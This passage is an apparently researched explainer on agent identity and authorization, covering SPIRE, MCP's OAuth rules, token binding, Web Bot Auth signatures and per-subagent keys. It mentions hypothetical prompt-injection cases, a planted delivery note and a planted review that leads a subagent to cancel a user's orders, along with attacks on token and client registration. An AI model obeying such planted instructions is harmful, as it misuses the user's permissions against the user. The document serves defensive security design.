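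Kasselman and colleagues warn that signed tokens, unlike mutual TLS, aren't tied to the connection that carries them, so someone who intercepts a request can try to relay or replay it. The serial number only prevents a token from being used twice, so a dishonest load balancer could hold back the original request, change the order number and send the altered version with the agent's genuine tokens. The change would go undetected because none of the four fields above is a digest of the request's content. WIMSE also offers an alternative, HTTP Message Signatures, which does cover the content. WIMSE has so far defined how to attach the proof token only to web requests, so an agent that reaches PostgreSQL through a proxy can't yet use it in a standard way.

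### NIST's concept paper and ten tenets

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed a project to demonstrate the same standards with agents and asked for comments. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, described SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to identify and authenticate agents. They asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries. They also asked how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

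The concept paper excluded agents from untrusted outside sources. These are the hardest case for SPIRE, whose checks work only where a company can install the helper and trusts the machine it runs on. NIST has since decided to include consumer uses. In its August post, NIST acknowledges that in those settings a business has little or no control over the agent's identity and may struggle to distinguish an agent from a person who has shared a password with it.

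Agents on employees' own computers cause a similar problem. NIST notes that developers often run these agents under their personal accounts. If SPIRE checked only a process's user account, it could not distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk, reports more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity program, said more respondents wanted standards to evolve from existing ones than wanted something revolutionary.

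The larger group's view has support elsewhere in the industry. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes giving every agent its own identity and life cycle, but by extending companies' existing identity systems instead of replacing them. NIST's August post takes a similar position. Shared passwords, long-lived keys and excessive permissions are old problems, and the post describes existing standards as a starting point that will need to evolve.

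On the other side, Aegis Labs (2026) told NIST that systems designed for people and service accounts don't fit agents well, and proposed treating agents as a third class of actor with its own authorization model. Commenters on NIST's post raised related objections. One wrote that permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Another, from Hushmesh, argued that an agent inherits the trust boundary of the organization that runs it, including its infrastructure, staff and key management. When agents from several organizations work together, each service has to trust all of those dependencies, and Hushmesh wants cryptographic links that would let services verify them.

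Both sides include companies with something to sell. Aegis Labs and Hushmesh promote their own designs, while Okta and Ping Identity benefit if agents use the systems their customers already have. The larger group has the better case on the narrower question of how to identify the program that opens a connection, since SPIRE and mutual TLS already do this and none of the objections shows that they fail at it. The objections concern what the program does after it connects and whom the service has to trust, and a new certificate format alone wouldn't settle either question.

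NIST published ten design principles on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an identity that is distinct from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes rise. The system should keep an agent's permissions separate from what the agent decides to attempt, and record its actions in a log the agent can't alter.

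Short-lived certificates contribute to several of these tenets by giving the agent its own name and making its credential temporary. They don't minimize its permissions, and they can't show that a person approved an action. To stop a misled agent, NIST recommends combining delegation, minimal permissions and fixed access rules that the agent can't influence. According to Biometric Update, NIST also acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. The NCCoE plans demonstrations and a practice guide to help close the gap. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now use for AI under a September 2026 executive order.) The IETF hasn't settled how to identify agents either. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We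 Identify an AI Agent?*, describes the question as a recurring theme at its 127th meeting.

### Which checks reach the model

The billing agent's certificate now depends on real checks instead of a file that an administrator had copied into place. But if the retailer rents its model, the weights are on another company's machines, and the SPIRE helper can inspect only its own machine. The signals that Kasselman and colleagues list for posture assessment have the same limit.

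| Signal | What it can establish about the agent program | What it can establish about a rented model |
|---|---|---|
| Platform and location data | The cluster, machine and account it runs under | Nothing |
| Software measurements and build records | Which container image is running and who built it | Nothing, because the image doesn't contain the weights |
| Evidence from security chips or enclaves | Which protected hardware and software it runs on | Nothing, unless the AI company supplies evidence from its own machines |
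| Configuration | Its settings, perhaps including a model name | Which model the program asks for, but not which weights answer |
| Statements by the operator | Whatever the retailer declares | The retailer's word, which may only repeat the AI company's |

Checking the configuration comes closest to detecting a change of model. The retailer could refuse to renew the certificate if someone changed the model name in the settings file, but its check would still pass if the AI company put new weights behind the old name.

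In the draft, the agent authenticates to the language model's service much as it does to a tool. The model's service also presents a TLS certificate, which shows the agent that it has reached the AI company's web address. Neither credential identifies the model's weights or reaches the orders database. Kasselman and colleagues also list what an audit log must contain, including the agent's identifier, the user, the action and any assessment that influenced the decision, but they don't require the model's name.

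For some purposes this doesn't matter. If the billing agent deletes invoices, the database's owner needs to know that the retailer's program did it, and the retailer has to answer for its choice of model. But a hospital that wants to admit only agents running a model it has tested can't rely on a SPIFFE certificate alone.

SPIRE improves on the shared key file when the retailer starts a second copy of the agent. Copies on different machines get different keys, so stealing one machine's key doesn't expose the other's. Both certificates still contain `spiffe://shop.example/billing-agent`, so if the database logs only that identifier, the logs don't show which copy sent a query. The retailer could register each copy under its own name, but would then have more entries to manage.

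Whether the check detects a change to the system prompt depends on where the retailer stores the prompt. If the prompt is inside the container image, editing it changes the image's digest, and a registration that specifies the old digest no longer matches. The new version gets no certificate until an administrator updates the registration, which gives someone a reason to review the edit. If the program loads the prompt from a database when it starts, editing the prompt doesn't change the image, so the program still gets a certificate.

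A company that runs the model itself can also measure the weights file, but the measurement still covers only files that stay fixed while the agent works. When customer 2093's message enters the agent's context, the image and the weights don't change, and the helper renews the certificate on schedule.

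## Access tokens for tools in the Model Context Protocol

SPIRE can name the retailer's agents because the retailer controls the machines they run on. It doesn't help when an employee installs an AI assistant on a laptop and connects it to another company's tool. That company hasn't inspected the laptop and may not know of the assistant's developer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard behind Supabase's connector, uses OAuth tokens instead of client certificates for such connections.

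Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in a standard format. An MCP client is the part of an agent program that fetches the server's list of tools and sends the model's tool requests to the server. The server may run on the same computer as the agent or be a remote web service.

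The first version of MCP required no authentication. Later revisions added OAuth in March 2025 and a check on each token's intended recipient that June, according to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026). *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists six further refinements in the revision of 28 July 2026, all long familiar to OAuth users.

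### One request to a courier's server

Priya works on the retailer's support desk and uses a desktop assistant made by a software company. She types "Where is the parcel for order 4417?" The courier runs an MCP server at `https://mcp.courier.example`, and Priya has an account there, but her assistant has never connected to it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the July 2026 rules, the call runs as follows:

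1. **Refusal.** The assistant sends its request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and returns the address of a metadata document.
2. **Discovery.** The document lists the authorization servers that the courier trusts to log users in and issue tokens. The assistant picks `https://login.courier.example`, fetches that server's own metadata and records its identifier.
3. **Client identification.** The assistant gives the authorization server its client ID.
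4. **Approval.** The assistant generates a random secret and opens the login page in Priya's browser. The link includes a digest of the secret, the assistant's callback address and the address of the MCP server. Priya logs in and approves.
5. **Code.** The authorization server sends her browser to the callback address with a one-time code.
6. **Token.** The assistant sends the authorization server the code, the secret itself and, again, the address of the MCP server. The authorization server checks the secret against the digest from step 4 and issues an access token.
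7. **Tool call.** The assistant repeats its first request with the token attached. The MCP server checks the token and returns the parcel's location.

Someone who intercepts the code in step 5 can't exchange it without the secret, which has not yet left the assistant and can't be worked out from the digest. OAuth calls this method Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE).

The authorization server records the MCP server's address in the token as the audience, and the MCP server must reject any token with a different audience. Suppose Priya also connects the assistant to a weather tool that uses the same authorization server. If the courier skipped the audience check, a dishonest weather tool could use the token it received to read her parcels. The July rules require clients to name the target server and servers to check the token's audience, but WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software,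 reports that many implementations still do neither.

The July revision also required the client to check who issued the code. If an assistant uses several authorization servers, a dishonest one could try to trick it into handing over a code from an honest one. If the response in step 5 includes the issuer's name, the client must compare it with the identifier recorded in step 2. Authorization servers are only advised to include the name. If a server neither includes it nor advertises that it does, the client continues without the check.

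Priya's approval covers certain scopes, which are named permissions such as `parcels:read`. If she later asks the assistant to redirect a parcel, the MCP server refuses and lists the scopes required, and the assistant opens the browser again. The new request also includes the old scopes, so permissions tend to grow. Dissanayaka (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that OAuth records consent only once, while the agent may make hundreds of calls afterwards that the user never pictured. An instruction planted in a delivery note could make the assistant use any scope Priya has already approved.

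### Identifying a client that nobody has registered

In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers an app with each authorization server in advance and receives a client ID. The developer of an AI assistant can't do this with every company that might run an MCP server. Earlier versions of MCP addressed this with dynamic registration, in which the app submits its name and callback address and receives a client ID automatically.

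An attacker can register in the same way. Zhou and colleagues describe servers that let an anonymous client choose any callback address. The attacker registers a client with a familiar name and their own callback address, then sends Priya a login link. If she approves, the authorization server sends the code to the attacker. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the request and generated the secret.

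Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers and found flaws in dynamic registration on 96.6% of them. Every server had at least one authentication flaw. They tested only servers that offered dynamic registration and that they could test from start to finish, so these rates don't apply to MCP servers in general.

The July 2026 rules deprecate dynamic registration in favour of client ID metadata documents. The client ID is now a web address, where the developer publishes a short file:

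```
{
  "client_id":     "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name":   "Desk Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

The authorization server fetches the file, checks that the `client_id` inside matches the file's address, and sends authorization codes only to the callback addresses the file lists. It can accept any developer's file or only those from selected domains. In its proposal for this change, the Model Context Protocol project says that trust comes from the client's domain. The project's *Client Registration* (2026) still puts advance registration first where the two companies have a relationship, and keeps dynamic registration as a fallback.

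An attacker can't publish a file at `assistant.example`, but can publish one elsewhere with the same `client_name`. The authorization server must therefore show the user the host name in the callback address. This helps little with desktop software, whose callback address is usually on the user's own computer. Another program on Priya's laptop could use the assistant's client ID, listen at the same local address and receive the authorization code. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the metadata file can't prevent this impersonation by itself. It advises authorization servers to display an extra warning and allows them to require attestation.

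The value `none` in the last line of the file means the client doesn't authenticate itself. A developer may publish a public key instead and have the client sign its token requests. This works for an agent on the developer's own servers, but if every copy of a desktop app included the private key, someone would soon extract it.

With or without a key, the client ID identifies a product. Every laptop running the assistant sends the same ID, and Dissanayaka notes that this does not authenticate a specific agent instance. The file needs only an ID, a name and callback addresses, so the developer can switch to another model without changing it.

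### Agents with no user present

The billing agent works at night, when nobody is there to approve anything. If it needs the courier's delivery records, it can use an optional addition to MCP. Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* describes how an agent obtains a token in its own name. The retailer first gives the courier the agent's public key. Each night the agent signs a statement with its private key and sends it to the authorization server:

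```
iss:  billing-agent                   (who signed)
sub:  billing-agent                   (who wants the token)
aud:  https://login.courier.example   (who should accept this)
iat:  02:00
exp:  02:05
```

The authorization server verifies the signature and issues an access token for the courier's MCP server. The Python SDK also accepts a statement that a workload identity system has already signed, so a retailer that uses SPIFFE may not need a separate key.

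The audience matters here too, because a dishonest authorization server that received a statement addressed to an honest one could present it to that server and obtain a token as the billing agent. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 JSON Web Token (JWT) Client Authentication* (Jones, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tightened the rules for the audience field because the old ones contained a security vulnerability. The field must now contain only the authorization server's identifier.

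The extension also lets an agent send a client secret, which is in effect a password. *SEP-1046* (McAdams, 2025), the proposal that led to the extension, recommends signed statements but predicts that developers in a hurry will mostly use secrets, because more systems support them. It deliberately omits mutual TLS to keep the number of options small.

The agent receives a bearer token whichever method it uses. The private key proves the agent's identity to the authorization server, but the MCP server never receives a signature from the agent, so a thief who copies the token from a log can use it without the key.

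### The agent and the user in one token

An access token may be a random string that the MCP server looks up, or a signed JWT that the server can read directly. With the field names that Kasselman and colleagues use, Priya's token might contain:

```
iss:        https://login.courier.example
sub:        priya-4471                              (the user)
client_id:  https://assistant.example/client.json   (the agent)
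aud:        https://mcp.courier.example
scope:      parcels:read
exp:        14:00
```

The courier can now write rules that depend on both the user and the assistant, and record both in its logs. It might let Priya redirect parcels on its website but not through an assistant, or block one assistant after a security problem without locking out the people who use it.

The evidence for Priya's identity is stronger than the evidence for the assistant's. Priya logged in, perhaps with a password and a code from her phone, so `sub` is as reliable as her login. The assistant supplied a public web address and did not use a key to prove its identity, so `client_id` depends on the callback address and on Priya noticing what she approved. By contrast, a signature supports the billing agent's name, and that agent's token names no user.

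A second optional extension lets the retailer decide centrally which MCP servers its staff may use. Staff log in through the retailer's own identity system, and the assistant exchanges the proof of that login for a token that the courier accepts.

### Why a tool must not forward the token

For parcels from abroad, the courier's MCP server has to query a customs broker. The July rules forbid the server from forwarding Priya's token to the broker, even though that would be the simplest program to write. The server has to act as a client of the broker and obtain a separate token from the broker's authorization server.

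If servers forwarded tokens, the broker would have to accept tokens meant for the courier, and the audience check would lose its purpose. The broker could also use Priya's token to read her parcels at the courier. According to Dissanayaka, someone could replay the token from any server in such a chain.

A drawback of separate tokens is that the broker no longer learns which agent started the request. The token it receives names the courier's MCP server as the client. If Priya also has an account with the broker and approves the connection, the token can name her too, but not her assistant. Such chains are common. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 obtained further permission from another service.

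A chain can also create a problem at the broker's authorization server, which treats every request from the courier as coming from one client. Priya may have already approved that client. If an attacker registers a new client with the courier and tricks her into starting a login, the broker may accept it because of her earlier approval. This is another confused deputy attack, but it doesn't require planted text. The July rules therefore require an MCP server in the courier's position to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before contacting the other service.

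### Binding the token to a key

The audience limits where a token works. To also limit who can use it, the authorization server has to tie the token to a key that the client holds. OAuth has two standard ways to do this.

Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *RFC 8705*, tie the token to a TLS certificate. The client connects to the authorization server over mutual TLS, and the server puts a digest of the client's certificate into the token:

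```
aud:  https://mcp.courier.example
cnf:  { "x5t#S256": digest of the client's certificate }
```

The client then connects to the MCP server with the same certificate. The MCP server accepts the token only if

```
SHA-256(certificate from this TLS connection) = x5t#S256
```

A thief who has only the token can't pass this check, because a different certificate would have the wrong digest and using a copy of the correct certificate requires its private key.

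The client can use a certificate from a certificate authority or one it signed itself. In practice, if a load balancer ends the TLS connection, the MCP server behind it never receives the certificate directly. If SPIRE replaces the billing agent's certificate every half hour, the digest changes each time and the agent needs a new token to match.

The other way is DPoP, the signed proof with each request that Fett and colleagues designed. Here the token contains a digest of the client's public key, in a field named `jkt`, and every request carries a fresh proof:

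```
jwk:    the client's public key
htm:    POST
htu:    https://mcp.courier.example
iat:    13:20:05
jti:    a unique serial number
ath:    digest of the access token
nonce:  a recent value from the server, if it issues them
(signed with the client's private key)
```

The MCP server checks the signature and the other fields, and compares the digest of the key in `jwk` with `jkt`. A thief with only the token would have to sign with a different key, whose digest would not match `jkt`. Like WIMSE's proof token, the proof passes through a load balancer intact.

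If each copy of the assistant generates its own key pair, DPoP would also let the courier tell whether two requests came from the same copy. Ten thousand laptops would share one client ID but have ten thousand different `jkt` values. The courier would still not know what any copy was running.

The proof covers less in MCP than on an ordinary website, where each operation tends to have its own address. An MCP client sends every tool request as a `POST` to the same address, with the tool's name and arguments in the body. The signature in Fett and colleagues' proof does not cover the body, so a proof made for looking up a parcel would also match a request to redirect one.

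| What the thief has | Plain bearer token | Certificate-bound token | DPoP-bound token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token | Can use it until it expires | Can't use it | Can't use it |
| The token and one intercepted proof | Not applicable | Not applicable | May get one altered request through while the proof is fresh, if the original hasn't arrived |
| The token and the private key | Not applicable | Can use it until it expires | Can use it until it expires |
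| Control of the running agent | Can send requests through the agent | The same | The same |

Long-lived access makes the problem in the first row more serious. An authorization server may issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. For clients that can't keep a secret, such as Priya's assistant, MCP requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token every time the client uses it. With DPoP, such a client's refresh token, like its access token, can't be used without the client's key.

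### What MCP requires

The July 2026 rules require neither method. Their list of underlying standards includes the one for bearer tokens but not RFC 8705 or RFC 9449 (DPoP). Under the rules, authorization servers should keep access tokens short-lived, and clients and servers must store them securely. The project's site lists only two official authorization extensions, one for agents without users and one for employers, and neither ties the access token to a key.

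WorkOS writes that OAuth 2.1 and MCP both recommend key-bound tokens as hardening, although MCP does so at most indirectly. Its rules tell developers to follow OAuth 2.1's security guidance, but their own text on stolen tokens doesn't mention binding tokens to a key.

The MCP rules permit certificate-bound tokens, since they can be sent in the usual header. DPoP fits less well because MCP clients must send `Authorization: Bearer` followed by the token, while DPoP replaces `Bearer` with `DPoP`. A client and server could still agree to use DPoP, but a client that implements only the MCP rules wouldn't support it.

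Some other systems have stricter requirements than MCP. According to WorkOS, FAPI 2.0, a security profile for open banking, requires one of the two methods, and the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorized request. Fett and colleagues doubted that audience checks, which MCP relies on, would be enough in practice. They wrote that many deployments had found these checks prohibitively cumbersome, and they considered binding tokens to a key more robust. MCP's choice is simpler for small developers, but a thief can still make full use of a stolen token at the one server it was meant for. Attackers used stolen tokens in the Salesloft Drift theft of 2025.

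### Servers outside the rules

Everything so far assumes that the server uses MCP's authorization at all, and the July rules make it optional. Zhou and colleagues measured how many remote servers did. They collected 28,715 possible addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each an MCP greeting, and found 7,973 live servers:

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
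| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

So about 70% either used a static credential or used none. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

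Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a higher figure from July 2026: 91.8% of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Padilla searched eleven sources instead of two and audited only some of the 640 servers he confirmed. Open servers are easier for an outsider to examine than locked ones, which may have raised the share. The set of servers also changes quickly, and 41.6% of those confirmed in one of his runs were gone three days later. Zhou and colleagues' study is the better guide to the overall mix, though neither study covers servers inside company networks.

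Local servers follow a different rule. The agent program starts such a server on the user's own computer and exchanges messages with it directly, without a network connection. The July rules say that these servers should not use the OAuth procedure and should take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings that a program receives when it starts. If the courier offered its tool as a local server, Priya might paste this line into the assistant's configuration file:

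```
COURIER_API_KEY=ck_live_83f0...
```

The assistant has little reason to authenticate itself to a local server that it has just started under Priya's account. But the server then calls the courier over the internet with the API key. This key is a static string with no audience or client ID, and any other program that can read Priya's files can send it too.

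## Signed web requests and the identity of a single session

Priya asks ChatGPT to find cheaper packing tape. ChatGPT opens a supplier's website, `tape.example`, in a browser on OpenAI's servers. The supplier has never dealt with Priya or OpenAI, so neither has a client ID or an access token for its site. The supplier may still want to know who is visiting, perhaps to limit how many pages a bot loads, or to admit a well-known assistant and block unknown scrapers.

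Websites usually identify visiting programs by their network addresses and by the User-Agent header, a line of text in which a program states its name. Any program can send another's name, and companies that rent servers from a cloud provider use the provider's addresses, so the address doesn't show which company is visiting. *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, an October 2026 opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, describes how Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a text snippet in each request, which Muse doesn't send. Even if it did, the snippet wouldn't prove that a request came from Muse, because another program could send the same text.

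### How ChatGPT signs a request

*HTTP Message Signatures*, by Backman, Richer and Sporny, describes how a program can sign chosen parts of a message sent over HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request pages. The sender can leave some parts unsigned because proxies may alter them on the way. The IETF published this standard as RFC 9421 in February 2024.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) adapts an existing way of signing web requests for use by bots. It specifies which parts of a request a bot must sign and where a website can find the bot's public key. The proposal, known as Web Bot Auth, is a working draft at the IETF. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which many websites use to filter their traffic, and Major works at Google.

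OpenAI already uses Web Bot Auth. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page that was current in late November 2026, ChatGPT's browser adds three headers to each request. Willison captured a signed request in August 2025. With the supplier's address filled in, it looks like this:

```
GET /rolls?width=50
Host: tape.example
Signature-Agent: "https://chatgpt.com"
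Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path" "signature-agent");
                 created=1754340838; expires=1754344438;
                 keyid="otMqcjr17mGy..."; nonce="_8jbGwfLcgt_...";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"; alg="ed25519"
Signature: sig1=(the signature, written as text)
```

The brackets list the parts that the signature covers. `@authority` is the website's host name, `@method` is the type of request (`GET` asks for a page) and `@path` is the page's address up to the question mark. The times are in seconds and are exactly one hour apart. `keyid` is a digest of the public key, and `nonce` is a random value. The browser signs this text:

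```
"@authority": tape.example
"@method": GET
"@path": /rolls
"signature-agent": "https://chatgpt.com"
"@signature-params": (everything after "sig1=" in Signature-Input)
```

The supplier then checks the request:

1. It reads the address in `Signature-Agent` and fetches OpenAI's list of public keys from `https://chatgpt.com/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, unless it has a recent copy.
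2. It finds the key that matches `keyid`.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and verifies the signature.
4. It checks that the signature hasn't expired. If it keeps a record of nonces, it also checks that this one is new.
5. It decides what visitors from `chatgpt.com` may do.

Anyone can write `https://chatgpt.com` in a header, but only OpenAI can publish keys at that address. The supplier can use those keys to check a request's signature without any earlier contact with OpenAI.

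In step 2 the supplier has to look up the address and the key together. Suppose an attacker visits as `bot.example`, and the supplier stores the attacker's public key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but gives `chatgpt.com` as the address. A supplier that searches its stored keys by `keyid` alone will find the attacker's key, accept the signature and attribute the request to ChatGPT. OpenAI can't detect or prevent this, because the supplier never consults OpenAI's directory.

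Step 3 is also easy to get wrong. Engineers at the ticket seller SeatGeek, who wrote their own check for ChatGPT's signatures, list several mistakes, including leaving the query string (the text after the question mark) in the path and assuming that the covered parts always come in the same order. Many sites can leave verification to the company that filters their traffic. OpenAI says that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel verify its signatures automatically.

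### What a copied request can still do

An outsider who copies the signed request from a log can't use it at another website, because the signature covers the host name. What the outsider can do at `tape.example` depends on which other parts it covers:

| Parts covered | What the outsider can send before the signature expires |
|---|---|
| Host name only | Any type of request to any page, with any content |
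| Host name, type and path | The same type of request to the same page, with a different query string or body |
| Host name, type and full address | The same type of request to the same address, with a different body |
| All of these and a digest of the body | The same request again |

Meunier and Major require only the coverage in the first row, plus the `Signature-Agent` header, but recommend covering more. The request Willison captured had the coverage in the second row. An outsider could change `width=50` to `width=75`, which would do no harm on a page of prices. Changing an order form would be riskier, because the quantity and delivery address are usually in the body.

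Unlike WIMSE's version of HTTP Message Signatures, Web Bot Auth doesn't require a digest of the request body, because most bots only read pages, and an agent would have to hold each body in memory to compute the digest before sending the request.

The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, so ChatGPT's one-hour limit was fairly strict. A nonce prevents reuse of a signature only if the website stores the nonce, and a large site needs a record that all its servers share.

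If someone steals the signing key, OpenAI can delete the public key from its directory, but the draft has no way to revoke copies that sites have already stored. A site may keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until it refreshes its copy. The sample directory in the draft lets sites keep a copy for a day.

### One key for many users

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone with a key published at the stated address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't prove that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorized the request. Here the address belongs to OpenAI, so the supplier learns that the request came from OpenAI's service. The signature doesn't identify Priya, her conversation or the model.

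Castle's *how to authenticate openai operator requests using http message signatures* reproduces OpenAI's directory from 2025, which contained a single key, valid from 1 January to 8 August. The request that Willison captured used that key. While it was the only key in the directory, every valid signature from ChatGPT's agent had to be made with it, whoever the user was.

Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classifies the agent as one that end users can control. One user may have it buy tape from a supplier while another has it copy that supplier's whole price list. If ChatGPT signs both users' requests with the same key, the supplier can't tell the users apart by their signatures. Blocking `chatgpt.com` to stop the copying would also block the user buying tape. The supplier could give each browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with later requests,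 but the signature in Willison's example didn't cover cookies.

OpenAI also encourages partner sites to let its verified browser through sign-in and checkout. At those points the site still has to identify the customer by a login or payment details.

Giving each user a key would let websites tell users apart, but Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a person, because websites could use it to track that person. They also recommend that websites limit how many keys they accept from one directory, since searching a long list takes time. A company with millions of users therefore couldn't simply publish a key for each of them.

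### An agent with three subagents

OAuth has a similar problem, because every running copy of a product uses the same client ID. The OAuth and WIMSE working groups discussed this in a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan writes that people working on these standards haven't always distinguished software from a particular instance of it.

The blog post *client instances are actors not new clients* uses a desktop app to explain the difference between a client and a client instance. The app's registration is the client, and the copy installed on Alice's laptop is an instance. A subagent with its own key is also an instance, but a user session isn't. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, uses "instance" more broadly to include "a specific agent session".

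Suppose Priya's assistant now runs on its developer's servers. To choose a tape supplier, the assistant starts three subagents, each with its own context. One collects prices, one checks delivery times and one reads reviews. All of them use a wholesale marketplace where Priya has an account. A review contains planted instructions, and the subagent that reads it starts cancelling her open orders. If the marketplace logs only the user and the client ID, it can't tell which of the four agents cancelled them.

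McGuinness's draft would give each subagent its own name and key:

1. The developer's system starts the subagent, gives it a key pair and signs a statement that links the key to an identifier, such as `reviews-3`. In McGuinness's example the statement is valid for five minutes.
2. The subagent sends this statement and the main agent's access token to the authorization server, and proves that it has the private key.
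3. The authorization server issues a new token bound to the subagent's key, with the same permissions or fewer.

In simplified form, the new token contains:

```
sub:        priya-4471
client_id:  https://assistant.example/client.json
scope:      reviews:read
act:        reviews-3      (the subagent)
  act:      main-1         (the agent that started it)
```

The marketplace can now log which subagent made each request and limit or block only that subagent. McGuinness acknowledges that preventing the damage still depends on permissions. Here, the subagent can't cancel orders because its scope is `reviews:read`.

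His draft doesn't allow using a key's digest as the instance's identifier. If the developer moved `reviews-3` to another machine and gave it a new key, the digest would change and the marketplace's log would appear to show a new subagent.

The token can also include the model's name and version, so the marketplace could let only newer models place orders. Usually, however, the developer supplies these details, and McGuinness warns that the authorization server can't detect a change of model if the developer fails to report it.

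Web Bot Auth can't yet describe such a chain. An agent and the remote browser it uses can both sign a request, but the two signatures show only that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, not that the agent authorized the browser to act for it.

### Shared keys, task keys and instance keys

The developer could also create one key for each task and share it among the main agent and its subagents. If the developer handles 10,000 tasks like Priya's a day, the options compare as follows:

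| | One shared key | A key per task | A key per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New keys a day | None on most days | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| What the key shows in a log | The developer's service made the request | Priya's task made the request | The subagent reading reviews made the request |
| What revoking the key stops | Every customer's agents | All four agents on Priya's task | The misled subagent |
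| What a thief can use the key for | Any customer's task | Priya's task | One subagent's work |

Generating a key takes a computer a fraction of a second. Most of the work comes afterwards, because under McGuinness's scheme each new key needs a signed statement and at least one token request, and someone has to maintain the system that issues them. If agents share a key or use one key per task, the developer has to either copy the private key to several agents, which gives a thief more places to steal it from, or run a separate service that signs for them.

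A website that receives signed requests has to verify each one. Meunier and Major suggest that a busy site could verify one signature and then give the agent a session credential for later requests. This saves computing time, but a thief could copy and use the credential.

A shared key is enough for reading public prices. If all the agents on a task have the same permissions, giving each task its own key lets the developer stop one task without affecting other customers. Separate instance keys are worth the extra work when subagents have different permissions or when an investigator may need to know which one acted. Their value depends on the developer's honesty, because a developer could give the same identifier to a hundred instances and the authorization server would have no way to know.

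### Linking a person's activities

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request for the IETF to hold a session on tracing what agents do for users across several services and organizations. The session took place at the November meeting. Better tracing would help when an agent makes a mistake, but the records could also reveal a great deal about the user.

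Flanagan objects that identifiers for agents could let different services link one person's activities. In one of her examples, someone asks an agent to book a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that sees only the flight booking learns little about the person. If the agent also contacts a clinic and the company holding the interview, and uses the same key at all three, anyone who obtains the three sets of logs can match the requests. If the person gives their name to one of the services, anyone who matches the requests can also tell who made the other two.

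A shared key protects the user better here because the key in the logs is the same for every customer, though cookies, logins and network addresses may still identify the user. Instance keys make it easier to match requests, and McGuinness acknowledges that services can link every request an instance makes during its lifetime. He recommends ending an instance when its task or session ends. That would prevent a service from linking this trip to the next one, but the requests to the airline, the clinic and the interviewing company would still be linked if they were part of one task.

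One possible reply is for the agent to reveal only what it is allowed to do. Flanagan points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. An airline needs the passenger's name, but a housing website doesn't need a name to answer a search. The website could accept a token that permits 50 searches today and names neither the user nor the agent.

This makes it harder to assign responsibility when something goes wrong, which Flanagan considers perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. The company that issued the token could keep a private record of the user and disclose it in a dispute. The company would then hold a record of the activities that the websites can't link, and the user would have to trust it to protect that record.

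Another option is to give the agent a different identifier for each service. The assistant's developer could compute one from a secret value:

```
identifier = H(developer's secret ‖ user ‖ service's address)
```

The clinic could recognize a returning patient's agent, but the agent's identifier there would differ from the one it used with the airline. The agent would also need a separate key for each service, because otherwise the services could link its identifiers by comparing public keys.

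McGuinness's draft makes this harder because an instance keeps one identifier for its whole life. The developer could start a separate subagent for each service, but each subagent's token would also name the main agent, `main-1`, so the airline and the clinic could match their records by that name. McGuinness includes the main agent's name so that a compromised agent can't hide by starting subagents. Omitting it would give the user more privacy, but two services under attack from the same agent would have to ask the developer whether their attackers were connected.

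## The Salesloft Drift token theft and keeping keys away from the model

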